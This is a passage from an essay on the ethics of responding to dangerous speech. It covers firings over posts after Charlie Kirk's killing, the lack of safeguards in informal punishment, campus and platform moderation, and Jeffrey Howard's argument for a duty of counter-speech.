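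Other disputes continue. Raw Story's *Judge rules against Hegseth in wrongful termination case* (2026) reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a fired Coast Guard contractor's suit against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The College Fix's *Fired U. Arkansas professor continues legal battle over online comments* (2026) reported in November that Emory, a private university, was asking a court to dismiss a similar claim.

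All these people wrote after the shooting, so none of them could have caused it. Those who celebrated were callous, and they may have slightly raised the chance that somebody would want to be the next admired killer. Those who only criticised Kirk's opinions did not raise that chance. Losing a career is a severe penalty for either group. By comparison, the French court that convicted Denis Leroy over his cartoon of the burning towers fined him 1,500 euros.

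An employer can reply that nobody is entitled to a particular job. That argument is strong when the employee's post affects the work, for instance if a teacher writes that pupils who admired Kirk deserve the same fate, but weak when the employer only wants angry strangers to stop calling.

Informal penalties also lack the safeguards of a trial. Nobody has to prove the accusation, hear the accused or keep the punishment within a set limit. If ten thousand strangers each send a woman one mildly insulting message, each can say that one message is a fair response to what she wrote, but together they may make her afraid to leave home. Derek Parfit's imagined torturers could make a similar excuse, because each of them adds only imperceptibly to the victims' pain. Careful critics can avoid much of this harm by condemning the post without naming an obscure author.

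Governments can misuse informal penalties too. Five days after the killing, Vice President J. D. Vance hosted Kirk's show and told listeners to call the employers of people who celebrated it. A government that cannot prosecute a speaker may be able to get her fired by encouraging people to complain to her employer, so distrust of officials is a reason to be wary of these campaigns as well as censorship.

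How much speech an institution should tolerate depends partly on its purpose. In December 2023 Elizabeth Magill resigned as president of the University of Pennsylvania after telling Congress that whether calls for the genocide of Jews broke the university's rules depended on context. Prindle Institute's *The Case for Allowing Advocacy of Violence on Campus* defends her answer. It argues that universities exist to test ideas, including terrible ones that are popular elsewhere, and so should restrict speech less than most workplaces do. They can still decide where and how people may argue for such ideas, since advocacy of violence can frighten the students it concerns. The argument is convincing for a seminar or debate, but much less so for a crowd outside a Jewish student's room.

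Online platforms can act much faster than courts. Twitter banned Trump on 8 January 2021, two days after the Capitol riot, because it feared further incitement. A new owner restored the account in November 2022, and lawsuits over the speech are still going on. Howard describes a common view that a platform, like a newspaper, may choose what to publish. That gives the company a legal right to remove a post, or to leave up one that calls for murder, but it does not show that either choice is good. Removal harms the speaker far less than prison does and limits the danger sooner, so a company can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a court needs. It should then be willing to hear an appeal and restore the post.

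### The duty to answer dangerous speech

Brandeis's remedy of "more speech" works only if somebody speaks, and Howard complains that its admirers often assume the right replies will appear on their own. He argues that people have a duty to speak against calls for violence. In his example, Samantha is trying to persuade Lenny that he ought to kill Victoria. Bart, a bystander, can rescue Victoria only by talking Lenny out of it, so he must try. Howard thinks this duty begins well before anyone is planning an attack, just as people who care about saving swimmers put up signs to warn of currents.

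Bart's duty does not depend on whether Samantha's speech is legal. Howard thinks a country can both ban dangerous speech and answer it, so it need not choose between them. Ordinary citizens may have to do more in the United States than in countries where the criminal law already reduces the danger.

The duty to answer dangerous speech is greater when the threatened harm is worse or more likely. People whom the speech targets may have to do less than others, because replying can expose them to retaliation. Each person can do less when many are already answering, but if nobody else is, those who are willing must do more than their fair share, just as a swimmer who sees others ignoring drowning children should rescue more than one. Howard leaves individuals much discretion about when to act, because it is hard to predict which speech is dangerous.

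Since the purpose is to protect Victoria, Bart must try to say something that will work. That can be hard because people tend to notice evidence for what they already believe, and groups of like-minded people often become more extreme as they talk. Howard also cites research in which corrections sometimes strengthened the mistaken belief. That effect now looks rare, since Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter found hardly any sign of it when they tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. Still, persuading people of a fact is easier than persuading them to give up a hatred, and a friend, a relative or a former member of the movement may have a much better chance than a stranger. Howard does not require a reply that would predictably achieve nothing, and he forbids one that would inflame the audience.

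By this standard, reporting someone's post to her employer is not counter-speech, because the people the post might have persuaded hear no argument against it.
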